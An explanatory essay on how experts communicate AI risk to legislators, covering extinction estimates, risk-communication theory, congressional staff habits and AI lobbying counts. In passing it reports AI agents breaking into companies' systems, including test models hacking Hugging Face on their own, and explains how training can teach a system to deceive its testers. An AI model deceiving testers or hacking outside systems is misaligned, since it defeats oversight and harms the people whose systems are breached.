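# Communicating AI risk to policymakers and the public: what the evidence supports

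## Who studies AI risk, who decides about it, and what passes between them

Risk communication is the exchange of information about a possible harm between the people who assess it and the people who must judge it or act on it. Researchers have studied it mostly in medicine and government regulation, such as when a doctor explains the risks of an operation or an agency warns shoppers about contaminated food. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject for the field and in some ways a harder one, because the harms under discussion range from lost jobs to human extinction, and extinction has no precedent and specialists disagree about how likely it is.

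The experts are people who study AI's capabilities or risks professionally. Many work for AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others are academics, such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, or evaluators at organizations such as METR, a nonprofit that measures whether AI systems threaten to harm society. Some work for governments, for example at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, or as AI safety researchers at the US Commerce Department. The decision-makers are legislators, ministers and officials with power over AI policy, and the staff who advise them.

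### A risk estimate reaches Congress

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on whether AI systems will keep to human intentions, publicly agreed. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

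That sentence is a risk estimate, a stated probability that a defined harm will occur within a defined period. The probability is above 10 percent, the harm is the death of all humans, and the period is ten years. Coxon had given a harm and a date but no probability.

Hubinger's estimate changed when it was reported. Hubinger had called it a personal view, and stressed that current models pose a relatively low risk and that the worry concerns future systems able to improve themselves. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, presented a minimum as an exact figure and left out "personally". The article's summary added the words "without proper safeguards", which are not in Hubinger's sentence and make the estimate conditional on safeguards being inadequate.

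Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the Commerce Department, said on a television talk show that he had read Coxon's whole thread. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that the thread reminded Cruz of asking Elon Musk, on his own podcast, for the odds that AI destroys humanity. Musk had answered 10 to 20 percent. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* notes that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whom Senator Bernie Sanders invited to brief lawmakers that same month, has given the same range for extinction within three decades.

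These figures sound alike but are not equivalent. Musk's, as Cruz retold it, has no time period. Hinton's, if spread evenly over thirty years, comes to roughly 3.5 to 7 percent per decade, which is below Hubinger's minimum. By December 2, Sanders was writing of AI's creators seeing "a significant chance of eliminating our species", with no number, in a post that Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reproduced.

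An information environment consists of the sources, people, incentives and time limits that determine what a group learns about a subject. By his own account, Cruz's information environment included a social media thread and a podcast. Framing is the choice of which aspect of a subject a message puts first. Hubinger put extinction first. President Donald Trump, asked about the warnings, said he had no concerns about extinction and immediately raised the danger of losing the AI race to China, as reported in The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*.

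Policymakers who question experts directly may still not get clear answers. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened a group of experts to discuss long-term risks. This was the eighth of nine forums held by the Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and three colleagues, which heard from more than 150 experts in all. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked for "concrete and sober terms", for specific policy solutions, and for an end to the usual comparisons of AI with fire, electricity or nuclear power. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), he then asked each person for their "p(doom)", insiders' slang for the probability that advanced AI proves disastrous for humanity. The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. The question defined neither the disaster nor the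 period, so even candid answers could have meant different things.

### Informing, persuading and getting people to act

People who talk about "getting the message across" often fail to distinguish between informing, persuading and prompting action. Suppose a Senate aide reads Hubinger's sentence. It has informed the aide's judgement if the aide can afterwards say correctly what Hubinger claimed, about which systems and over what period. It has persuaded the aide if the aide comes to believe that the risk is that high. It has led to action if the aide drafts a bill.

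*Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a guide by advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration, makes a similar division. Its chapter on goals, by Noel Brewer of the University of North Carolina, lists sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behaviour. Changing beliefs covers both understanding a claim and accepting it. For AI the two need to be separated, since a legislator can understand Hubinger and still think he is wrong.

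Brewer's more useful point is that the right aim depends on how much is known about the remedy. Doctors did not know the best treatment for men with a raised result on a prostate cancer test, so the right aim was to explain the options and let each man choose. When eggs carried salmonella, the agency wanted people not to eat them. In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress were proposing, among other things, a requirement that developers be able to shut down dangerous systems, mandatory testing with government experts, and a ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities). As long as experts disagree about which of these would help, AI policy looks closer to the prostate case, though an advocate who considers the remedy settled will see it as closer to the salmonella case.

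Achieving one aim of communication does not guarantee achieving the next. Brewer reports that people who feel at risk are somewhat more likely to protect themselves, but that many well-designed campaigns failed to change behavior. People can also act before they understand a risk. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of the House on AI within days of the September warnings, but that does not show how she interpreted the 10 percent.

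How a message about AI risk should be judged depends heavily on its aim, as the best-known message in the field shows. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at its release. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) emphasised. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "open up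 discussion". The statement gives no probability, time period or policy, so it is not a risk estimate.

The statement did well by that standard. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) judge it instead by whether it mobilised people, and find little sign that it did. They grant that it won more public and media attention than any similar effort, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, and the share of people telling pollsters that they worried about losing control of AI held at around 60 percent. Search counts are a rough measure of political will, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the statement. The paper also predates September 2026, when warnings of extinction plainly stirred lawmakers. But AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems that summer, so the effect of the warnings is hard to separate from the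 effect of the break-ins.

### The case for testing messages first

After 2023 more organisations took up existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most had to explain themselves to outsiders, and some of their funders began to ask how well they did it. The Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants in this area, paid for a review, *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*. It was published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its main advice was to test messages on their intended audience. A companion study, *Communication by existential risk organizations*, drew on interviews with 31 representatives of such organisations, most of which worked mainly on AI, and concluded that communication in the field was generally weak.

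The review is a call for guidance more than a body of proof. Its author left most of the recommendations without individual citations because nearly every source contained them. Agreement among handbooks is worth something, but handbooks copy one another, and most of these concern health or environmental hazards. The case for testing is therefore better judged as an argument:

1. Experts and decision-makers learn about AI from different sources.
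2. Experts are poor judges of what outsiders will understand.
3. Mistakes are costly, because attention is scarce and first impressions last.
4. Trying a message on members of its audience exposes misunderstandings that its writers miss.
5. So communicators should test their messages before using them.

The interviews support the first premise from the experts' side. Many staff in these organisations worked and socialised mainly with other effective altruists, and some had never held a job outside the movement. They spoke of having to adjust for outsiders and of not using up "weirdness points", meaning other people's limited tolerance for unusual ideas. Legislators' offices are short of money and time.

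The fullest statement of the second premise comes from Julie Downs of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote the FDA guide's chapter on evaluation. Downs argues that someone who has spent a career on one hazard tends to assume that anyone who knew about it would act, and forgets that for most people it is one problem among many. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Risk communicators need training that resonates with their real world experience*, Alma Cristal Hernandez Mondragon, who coordinated a science advice course in Mexico, makes the related complaint that scientists learn to express uncertainty in technical language that often translates badly into policymaking. Downs's examples come from public health, such as adults lecturing teenagers about drugs. Extending them to AI researchers and senators is an inference, but a plausible one given how the organisations in the interviews check their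 work. Many show drafts to relatives or friends outside the field. They would have liked to use focus groups or surveys but could not afford them.

The third premise is the weakest. Attention is certainly scarce, and Downs notes that people dismiss warnings on a computer screen without reading them. The reviewer adds that a message is almost impossible to withdraw once public, and Hubinger's rounded-down 10 percent supports this. But the claim that first impressions last fits Congress less well. Cruz had heard Musk's figure a year before he read Coxon's thread, and the second warning revived the first. Senators heard about extinction in 2023 and again in 2026. A clumsy first briefing may waste one opportunity without ruling out later ones.

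The fourth premise depends on what the test measures. Downs distinguishes formative evaluation, which shapes a message while it is still a draft, from outcome evaluation, which checks whether the finished message did what its makers intended. A formative test of Hubinger's sentence might ask a dozen legislative aides to read it and explain in their own words what would happen, by when, and whether he meant today's models. If half of them answered "there is a 10 percent chance that ChatGPT kills us", he would know what to rewrite. Asking them how well they had understood it would be far less useful, because people judge their own knowledge poorly.

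### Doubts about testing

Message tests measure what their designers choose to measure, and much of the money in this field comes from people with a policy in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and ranked the themes by their potential to mobilise. Such a ranking may be sound, but it doesn't show whether anyone came away with a more accurate picture of AI. The researchers want campaigners to lead with jobs and children, partly because public pressure on those subjects could bring about rules against graver dangers. This can be defended as starting with what people already care about, or criticised as winning support for one thing by talking about another. The FDA guide's editors distinguish risk communication from public relations by its commitment to accuracy and its avoidance of spin, and a test of persuasive power alone can't show whether a message meets that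 standard.

The obvious remedy is to test comprehension first and reject any version that increases both agreement and misunderstanding. This works for questions with a right answer, such as what Hubinger claimed, but not for the size of the risk, because experts have not agreed on how large it is.

The other difficulty is that findings about which dangers seem remote to people can become outdated within a year. Trippenbach and colleagues based part of their argument on a survey conducted in June 2025, and they explained the public's indifference partly by the fact that a runaway AI was unlike anything in human experience. A year later, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked another company, Hugging Face, on their own.

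Findings about how to express risk ought to last longer, since the way people read "more than 10 percent" or "likely" should not change with each new AI model. The reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum is less hopeful, and warns that a patient told of a "likely" surgical complication will understand the word differently from someone reading it in a Twitter headline about AI catastrophe. If that is right, communicators cannot simply apply results from medicine to AI risk, and must run new tests on a subject that keeps changing.

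The tests can be small. The FDA guide includes methods for practitioners with no budget, and a few conversations with the right readers take only days. Even that would have been too slow for Hubinger, who answered Coxon within about a day. But an organisation that expects its researchers to face the question again could test a few candidate sentences beforehand, with the time period and qualifications built in so that they are harder for a headline writer to drop. Some people interviewed for the companion study would spend the money differently, because they strongly believed that the main problem with communication about existential risk is that there is too little of it.

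## Theories of why expert knowledge fails to reach decision-makers

Social scientists use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people disagree with experts because they lack the experts' facts, and will agree once someone supplies them. If this were true of AI risk, experts could solve the main communication problem by saying more. The model predicts that a senator who learned how developers train their systems, what those systems did in safety tests and what probability researchers put on extinction would end up about as worried as the researchers.

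The deficit model, which blames a lack of knowledge, is partly right, since people cannot weigh a danger they have never heard of. But surveys have found only a weak relationship between how much textbook science people know and how favourably they view science. AI experts also disagree with one another despite their knowledge. Defenders of the model could argue that this is because the decisive facts are still missing. If so, experts don't yet have those facts to pass on to decision-makers.

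### How risk researchers stopped relying on numbers

Many of the people who gave up the deficit model had tried it first. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), Baruch Fischhoff, a decision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, looked back on twenty years of such attempts, mostly with industrial and environmental hazards. He sorted them into stages and gave each a slogan beginning "All we have to do is".

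Engineers began by getting the numbers right. They calculated the risk of a plant, reduced it until it looked acceptable and saw nothing to discuss. This was often enough, because many hazards attract no attention. When a hazard did attract attention, the engineers' earlier silence looked suspicious, so they released their numbers much as they had produced them. Confused readers added their own uncertainty to the analysts'. Suspicious readers moved the estimates up or down to correct for the bias they expected. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is open to the same adjustment. Senators will lower it if they think Anthropic's staff exaggerate the power of their product, and raise it if they think employees hold back.

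According to Fischhoff, some of the earliest risk research found that experts and laypeople could agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is. Laypeople may give more weight to the possibility of a catastrophe. Scientists can try to estimate how large the catastrophe might be, but how much weight to give it is a question of public policy.

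Communicators then tried explaining the numbers, including how uncertain they were. Audiences used to confident experts could mistake this candour for evasion, or conclude that one scientist's guess was as good as another's. Long explanations also made the few facts that mattered hard to find. Fischhoff describes a way of identifying those facts, which Jon Merz applied to carotid endarterectomy, an operation on an artery in the neck. Merz modelled the patient's choice and found that only a few of the possible side effects would make a practical difference to it. A similar calculation for AI might show that a senator deciding on mandatory testing would vote the same way whether the estimated risk was 5 percent or 20 percent, in which case defending an estimate of 10 percent would be a waste of time.

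Explaining a new risk by comparing it with one people already took worked badly. Most such comparisons reveal little about whether the new risk is acceptable, because people reasonably accept large risks for large benefits and refuse small risks that bring them no benefit. A manual for chemical plant managers repeatedly warned that using its table of risk comparisons could severely damage their credibility.

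Communicators then learned to describe what people stood to gain, to treat them with respect and finally to consult them early enough to affect the analysis. Fischhoff saw consultation as a source of knowledge as well as a courtesy. Residents who doubt an official evacuation plan may know better than the planners how people like themselves behave. Legislative staff may likewise know that an agency lacks the people to enforce a testing rule that AI researchers favour.

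Fischhoff offers this as a personal and speculative history, and admits that nobody had documented the field's development systematically. The account draws on his experience in the field and does not measure how much each stage improved on the one before. Each stage also builds on the earlier ones, so communicators who gave up the deficit model still had to provide facts. The best outcome Fischhoff hoped for was "fewer, but better conflicts".

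### Two communities, or a spectrum

Even a well-made message may fail if experts and officials want different things from it. The American social scientist Nathan Caplan argued in 1979 that researchers and government policymakers form two communities with their own values, languages and rewards. He described social scientists as concerned with pure science and esoteric questions, and policymakers as "action-oriented, practical persons concerned with obvious and immediate issues" (quoted in Newman, Cherney and Head, *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*).

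Academics and officials differ in their incentives, time horizons and standards of proof. Academics advance by publishing, while officials advance by dealing with urgent problems. One Australian interviewee complained that academics who are asked how to improve hospitals promise an answer in two years. *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on how scientists warn officials about eruptions, describes a similar gap in what each side accepts as reliable evidence, a convincing argument and a proper statement of uncertainty. An AI researcher may want many more experiments before asserting that a model deceives its testers, while an official who must vote within days may find one vivid incident sufficient.

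Caplan's theory predicts that officials will not read good research on AI risk if it answers a question they aren't asking or arrives after the vote. The theory fits AI imperfectly. Caplan's critics and followers mostly describe slow academics and hurried officials, but AI developers release new models within months and a bill can take years, so officials may be the slower group in this case. Many AI experts also work for companies, where their rewards depend on products as well as papers.

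Newman, Cherney and Head argue that the boundary between the research and policy communities is porous. They surveyed 2,084 Australian public servants between 2011 and 2013 and interviewed 126 officials. Of the survey respondents, 58 percent used databases of academic work, and more than 60 percent had drawn on academic research in something they wrote during the previous year. Only 28 percent said that they always or usually adapted such research to inform policy. Average answers fell near the middle of the scale, and the researchers reason that they should have been low if the two communities were separate. They propose a spectrum, on which some officials use research heavily and others hardly at all.

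This refutes only an extreme version of Caplan's theory, in which almost no research reaches officials. In many cases managers passed the questionnaire to their staff, so nobody knows how well the respondents represent the public service. Officials can also cite research that did not influence them. One interviewee from a state education department used the phrase "policy-based evidence" to describe how officials adopt a study that supports the position they have already chosen and discard a whole body of work that challenges it.

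The interviews are more useful for showing a division within government, between officials and politicians. A senior official said that politicians "don't have to be evidence-based", because voters elected them to deliver particular things. A technical briefing that impresses staff at the US Commerce Department might therefore fail to persuade a senator. If the boundary between experts and government is porous, AI experts would do well to look for aides who already read research. Some experts, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute, now work inside government.

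### Credible, relevant and fair

Cash, Clark and colleagues argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) that knowledge influences decisions only if its users see it as credible, salient and legitimate. It is credible if they think it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice they face and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they think the people who produced it followed a fair process and considered the interests and values at stake. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) brought the argument to a wider audience.

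Cash and colleagues argue that knowledge must reach a threshold on all three qualities, so strength in two cannot make up for weakness in the third. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because its scientists had asked questions that were of little interest to governments. Developing countries questioned the early work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on climate change, because few of their own scientists took part.

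Their best success story comes from Nebraska, where farmers were draining an aquifer. Farmers and water managers chose the questions for a computer model, such as what a cap on pumping would achieve. Federal geologists built the model and had it peer reviewed, and a local water manager and an agricultural adviser acted as go-betweens. In parts of Texas without go-betweens, managers realised by the late 1990s that they needed to limit pumping but had no evidence to convince local people.

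The 2003 article draws on more than 30 case studies. Such cases can show how officials came to ignore a report, but Cash and colleagues do not say how much of each quality is needed, so after any failure an analyst can find one that fell short. Nebraska and Texas may also have differed in ways other than their go-betweens.

For AI, the theory predicts that officials will disregard even accurate reports if they distrust the process that produced them. Anthropic or OpenAI can assess an unreleased model with knowledge that outsiders lack, but a legislator may feel that the company is judging itself. A panel without company staff would look fairer but would lack some of that knowledge. Cash and colleagues describe many such trade-offs and admit that they have no formula for balancing them.

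Experts find it especially hard to earn credibility on human extinction. People who cannot check a claim themselves judge it by who made it and whether those experts have been right before. Unlike forecasters of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, AI experts cannot build a track record on extinction. They would have to earn trust with nearer-term forecasts, such as when a model will be able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack.

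### The mental models method

A legislator who trusts a report still interprets it through a mental model, a working picture of how a hazard arises and what would stop it. Granger Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues developed a method for finding out what is in that picture before anyone writes a message. Fischhoff presents it as an answer to people who care less about estimates than about how a risky process works. It has five steps:

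1. Researchers draw an influence diagram, a chart whose arrows link the factors that create or control the hazard, as science understands them.
2. They interview members of the audience, using both open and structured questions.
3. They compare the interviewees' beliefs with the diagram, and note what is missing, what is right and what is wrong.
4. They write a message that fills the gaps, reinforces the correct beliefs and corrects the mistaken ones.
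5. They test the message on readers and revise it.

Open questions matter because a direct one, such as "Could training cause this?", would itself teach the interviewee that training is a possible cause.

Suppose researchers want legislative aides to understand how an AI system could come to deceive its testers. Here, deception means producing output that gives testers a false belief because training rewarded such output. In the experts' diagram, an arrow runs from how developers score answers during training to the behaviour the system learns. If graders cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, training reinforces both. Other arrows run from the learned behaviour to misleading output during a test, and from monitoring to the chance that somebody notices. The diagram may include a malicious developer as a possible cause, but it does not need to include consciousness.

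An interviewer asks an aide how an AI system might come to mislead the people testing it. The aide answers that somebody would have to program it to lie, and a machine can't really lie unless it is conscious. When the interviewer asks what would prevent this, the aide suggests inspecting the code and prosecuting whoever wrote the harmful part.

The aide is right that people are accountable for what they build and that bad actors are one source of danger, but overlooks training. This matters for policy because someone who thinks harmful behaviour must come from an instruction in the code will see little point in testing a system that contains no such instruction. The belief about consciousness also turns a practical question about output into a philosophical one that nobody will settle before the vote.

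So the researchers draft a message for those two points: "Developers train an AI system by rewarding answers that score well, rather than by writing out its behaviour as instructions. If misleading answers score well, the system can learn to produce them, whether or not it is conscious. Reading the code may not reveal this, so testers also need to examine what the system does."

The researchers give the draft to aides who have not seen it before and describe a new case, in which a company has found no harmful instructions in its AI system's code. They then ask whether the system could still mislead its testers. An aide who says yes and mentions training has understood the draft. If an aide says that the system must secretly resent its makers, the aide has replaced one misconception with another, and the researchers have to rewrite the draft.

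The method works best when experts agree on the diagram. AI researchers broadly agree on how training works, but not on how likely it is to produce systems that escape human control. A diagram with only one camp's arrows would present an opinion as settled science. Disputed arrows could be marked as disputed, though this would make the message longer. Some differences between the experts' diagram and the audience's beliefs will also be the experts' mistakes, as with the residents and the evacuation plan. Only interviews with lawmakers can establish what they believe about AI.

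### Facts, trust and values

An aide who fully understands how AI systems are trained may still oppose mandatory testing. The German sociologist Ortwin Renn explains this by distinguishing three levels of debate about risk, which *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* sets out in a table. When people disagree about technical facts, experts can help by providing clear information. When they disagree about whether the institutions in charge are competent and trustworthy, Renn calls for dialogue, regular consultation and performance that meets public expectations. When they disagree about values and worldviews, he calls for mediation as well, with fair representation for everyone affected.

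Some disagreements about AI policy would remain even if the risk were known precisely. Suppose researchers could prove that AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction within ten years unless governments slow its development. Two senators who accepted that figure could still disagree about whether to trust a federal agency with the power to halt training. Even if both trusted the agency, they could disagree about how much medical progress to give up for safety, or how much risk to accept of China taking the lead.

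People do not always argue openly about what divides them. Fischhoff observes that people who feel a company or agency has treated them shabbily discover that this gives them no legal standing, whereas a complaint about risk does, so they complain about risk. Likewise, an argument over the probability of extinction may actually be about distrust of AI companies. Renn's scheme classifies such disagreements, but a communicator still has to ask a particular senator questions to find out which kind applies.

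### Whether experts may persuade

Experts also disagree about their own role because their values differ. In *Five rules for evidence communication*, Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should help people make up their own minds. Their five rules are to inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and warn people in advance about misinformation. The group, which included the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter, reasoned that audiences pay attention to communicators' motives. When it asked people in 13 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic why they trusted some sources and not others, many cited what they thought the sources' motives were.

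Blastland and colleagues illustrate how omitting uncertainty can mislead by citing a January 2018 BBC report that UK unemployment had fallen by 3,000. The margin of error was plus or minus 77,000, so the figures could not show whether unemployment had fallen. Under the same rules, Hubinger would have presented his estimate alongside those of experts who disagree with him and explained its basis.

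Three of the five people who wrote the rules later helped to test them. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned British adults to read either a persuasive official message or a version rewritten to follow the rules. Nearly 2,000 people read about COVID-19 vaccines, and they trusted the two versions about equally. Another test, with 1,034 people, used messages about a proposed nuclear power plant. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the rewritten version 4.92 for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 4.70. This small gain came mainly from readers who were initially neutral or sceptical.

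Yet the people who read the persuasive version supported the nuclear plant more. Kerr and colleagues could not tell whether that version had increased support or the balanced one had reduced it. Either way, a communicator who wants the plant built would choose a different text from one who wants readers to trust the information. The participants were also members of the public, and officials need more from a message. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind this work, reports in a leaflet on policy evidence that policymakers particularly wanted to know about financial costs and negative consequences. An estimate of extinction risk alone does not cover either of these for any policy they might adopt.

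Supporters of advocacy by scientists reply that when experts stay neutral, policymakers are left to hear from people who aren't. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *How to "Mind the Gap"* summarises an article arguing that, without such advocacy, policymakers will rely on biased but persuasive stories from vested interests instead of struggling through obscure and equivocal papers. Rose's *Five ways to enhance the impact of climate science* argues more mildly that evidence alone rarely drives policy, so scientists must present it persuasively alongside the other factors that policymakers consider. *Beyond advocacy* (Garrard, Fidler and colleagues, 2016) notes that decades of debate have brought little agreement, and that many scientists still hold back for fear of crossing the line into advocacy.

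The warning about vested interests is plausible for AI, where companies with much to gain lobby the same legislators. But if the problem is that scientific papers are obscure, that is at least as good a reason to write more clearly as it is to take sides. Blastland and colleagues concede that informing and persuading lie on a continuum. They ask researchers to choose their place on it consciously, and accept that political communicators often have duties that push them towards persuasion.

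The remaining dispute is mostly about concealment. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* criticises messages that steer people while appearing to be plain information, arguing that they threaten trust and cooperation, but it does not call all persuasion impermissible. By that standard, when campaigners lead with jobs and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues want, their approach is easier to defend if they admit what else they hope to win. An expert can also present the evidence on both sides and then say openly which law to pass. Kerr and colleagues raise the possibility of such a message but did not test one.

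## What experts and decision-makers read, hear and have time for

An expert's message, whether meant to inform or to persuade, competes with everything else that reaches a legislator that week. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, released a paper called *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming*. AI researchers could read it as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. Legislators were more likely to encounter it in another form. Leticia García Martínez briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) recommends a video that explains the paper's results in under two minutes. García Martínez also often refers to an article about them in The Times.

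### Where experts get their information

The sources that García Martínez cites to other advocates are typical of the field, though they are one advocate's references and not a survey. They include the preprint, an essay from the discussion site LessWrong, and a podcast in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that people understand about 3 percent of how AI systems work. Experts also read system cards, the reports developers publish with a new model on what it can do and how it behaved in safety tests. The interviews with existential risk organisations showed that experts also talk to one another, often in a circle with few outsiders.

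Fewer people have access to unreleased models than to any other source of information. Employees of Anthropic or OpenAI can see how a new model behaves while others wait for the system card. In April 2026 Anthropic did not release its Mythos Preview model to the public because it feared people would use it to exploit security flaws. Most academics who wanted to assess that danger had to rely on what the company told them.

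This information goes out of date quickly. Developers have replaced the models in the scheming paper several times since 2024, and García Martínez advises advocates to keep looking for newer studies. Even Stanford HAI, the institute that runs a three-day AI course for congressional staff, says researchers struggle to keep up. Peer review can take longer than a model stays current, so experts work from preprints and posts that independent reviewers may not have checked. An official used to published studies may reasonably find that odd.

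### Inside a legislator's office

According to García Martínez, a British MP has about three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly any office can spare anyone to study AI.

García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She judged that 80 to 85 percent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for a task such as drafting a speech. The percentage is her impression from conversation, not a test result, and ControlAI's case for more briefings is stronger the less legislators know. The parliamentarians she met had also all agreed to a meeting about AI risk. They may have been more curious than their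 colleagues, in which case Parliament as a whole knew less than her estimate suggests, or they may have come because they felt ignorant. The staffing figures don't depend on her judgement, and anyone can check them.

Offices in the US Congress are larger, but their staff also cover many subjects. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a fisheries biologist, became a Senate staff member about twenty years ago and was soon responsible for clean energy and toxic waste sites, because colleagues regarded her as a "science person". She interviewed 30 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants about where they get scientific information for *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). Nearly all of them ranked guidance from party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists above expertise from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. None would call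 a scientist first with a question about science. Junior staff tended to search the internet or turn to the Congressional Research Service, which writes reports for members.

Staff had a reason for preferring people they already knew. One legislative assistant told Kirshenbaum that visitors announce a crisis all day long and that 95 percent of the time they are not telling the truth. To staff, an AI researcher they have never met who warns of extinction looks much like those visitors.

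Thirty interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and the questions were about science in general. But Kirshenbaum had not expected academic scientists to rank so low, so she probably did not steer interviewees towards that answer. Her results also fit the division between officials and politicians that Newman, Cherney and Head found in Australia.

Congressional staff now also get information from chatbots, which AI companies themselves supply. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, describes aides who draft amendments with chatbots. One House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives, and compares it to talking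 to an expert who may not be completely right. A member of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the summary of an amendment to a defence bill.

The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use. An aide who asks such a system how dangerous AI is will get a reply in seconds, faster than any researcher could give one, but it comes from a product whose maker has a stake in the answer. The Post's reporters did not find that chatbots had slanted anyone's view of AI policy, but an office without its own expert would struggle to notice if they had.

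### Counting the lobbyists

Lobbyists are among the people staff consult most. Several groups have tried to count lobbyists, and most of these groups want tighter rules on AI or lobbying.

In an Effective Altruism Forum post, lgonza and a co-author from the volunteer group Torchbearer Community found 530 AI-related meetings with AI companies and their allies in British ministers' published lists of meetings from October 2024 to December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 AI-related meetings, and industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, compared with 28 for all voices from outside industry combined.

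The two writers have an obvious interest, which they disclose. ControlAI staff helped to found Torchbearer Community, ControlAI commented on a draft, and the post recommends giving ControlAI more money. The writers compare the industry's meetings with ministers to ControlAI's briefings of ordinary members of Parliament, but admit that the two aren't equivalent and that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

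A separate count supports the general scale. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) reports 42 AI-related lobbying engagements with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and almost 500 in 2025. The organisation campaigns against corruption and wants stricter disclosure, so a large number helps its case too. Both counts depend on the same kind of official record, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

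Those records contain little detail. The technology department's list for October 2025 (DSIT, 2026) gives the purpose of a meeting with the data-centre company CoreWeave as "To discuss AI infrastructure". Microsoft's meeting that month was an introductory one about the UK technology landscape, so anyone counting meetings about AI has to decide whether to include it. The lists also omit much contact. Ministers do not have to report WhatsApp messages or unplanned phone calls, and special advisers do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists.

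Transparency International UK also examined what lobbyists in Scotland wanted in 103 AI-related meetings since 2022. They promoted wider use of AI or the building of infrastructure for it in 63 percent of the meetings, and discussed its risks in only 9 percent.

The consumer group Public Citizen, which favours regulating AI, searched five years of US lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres or autonomous vehicles. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reports that 3,570 people lobbied on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. Many lobbyists have several clients, so Public Citizen also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce alone used 91 lobbyists.

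These totals count someone who mentioned AI in one filing the same as someone who worked on nothing else. The totals also depend on the search terms used. Tanglis and O'Grady found 1,024 organisations lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, while OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, found 774 lobbying on AI, according to Truthout. Both counts have multiplied since 2022. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts spending on AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million.

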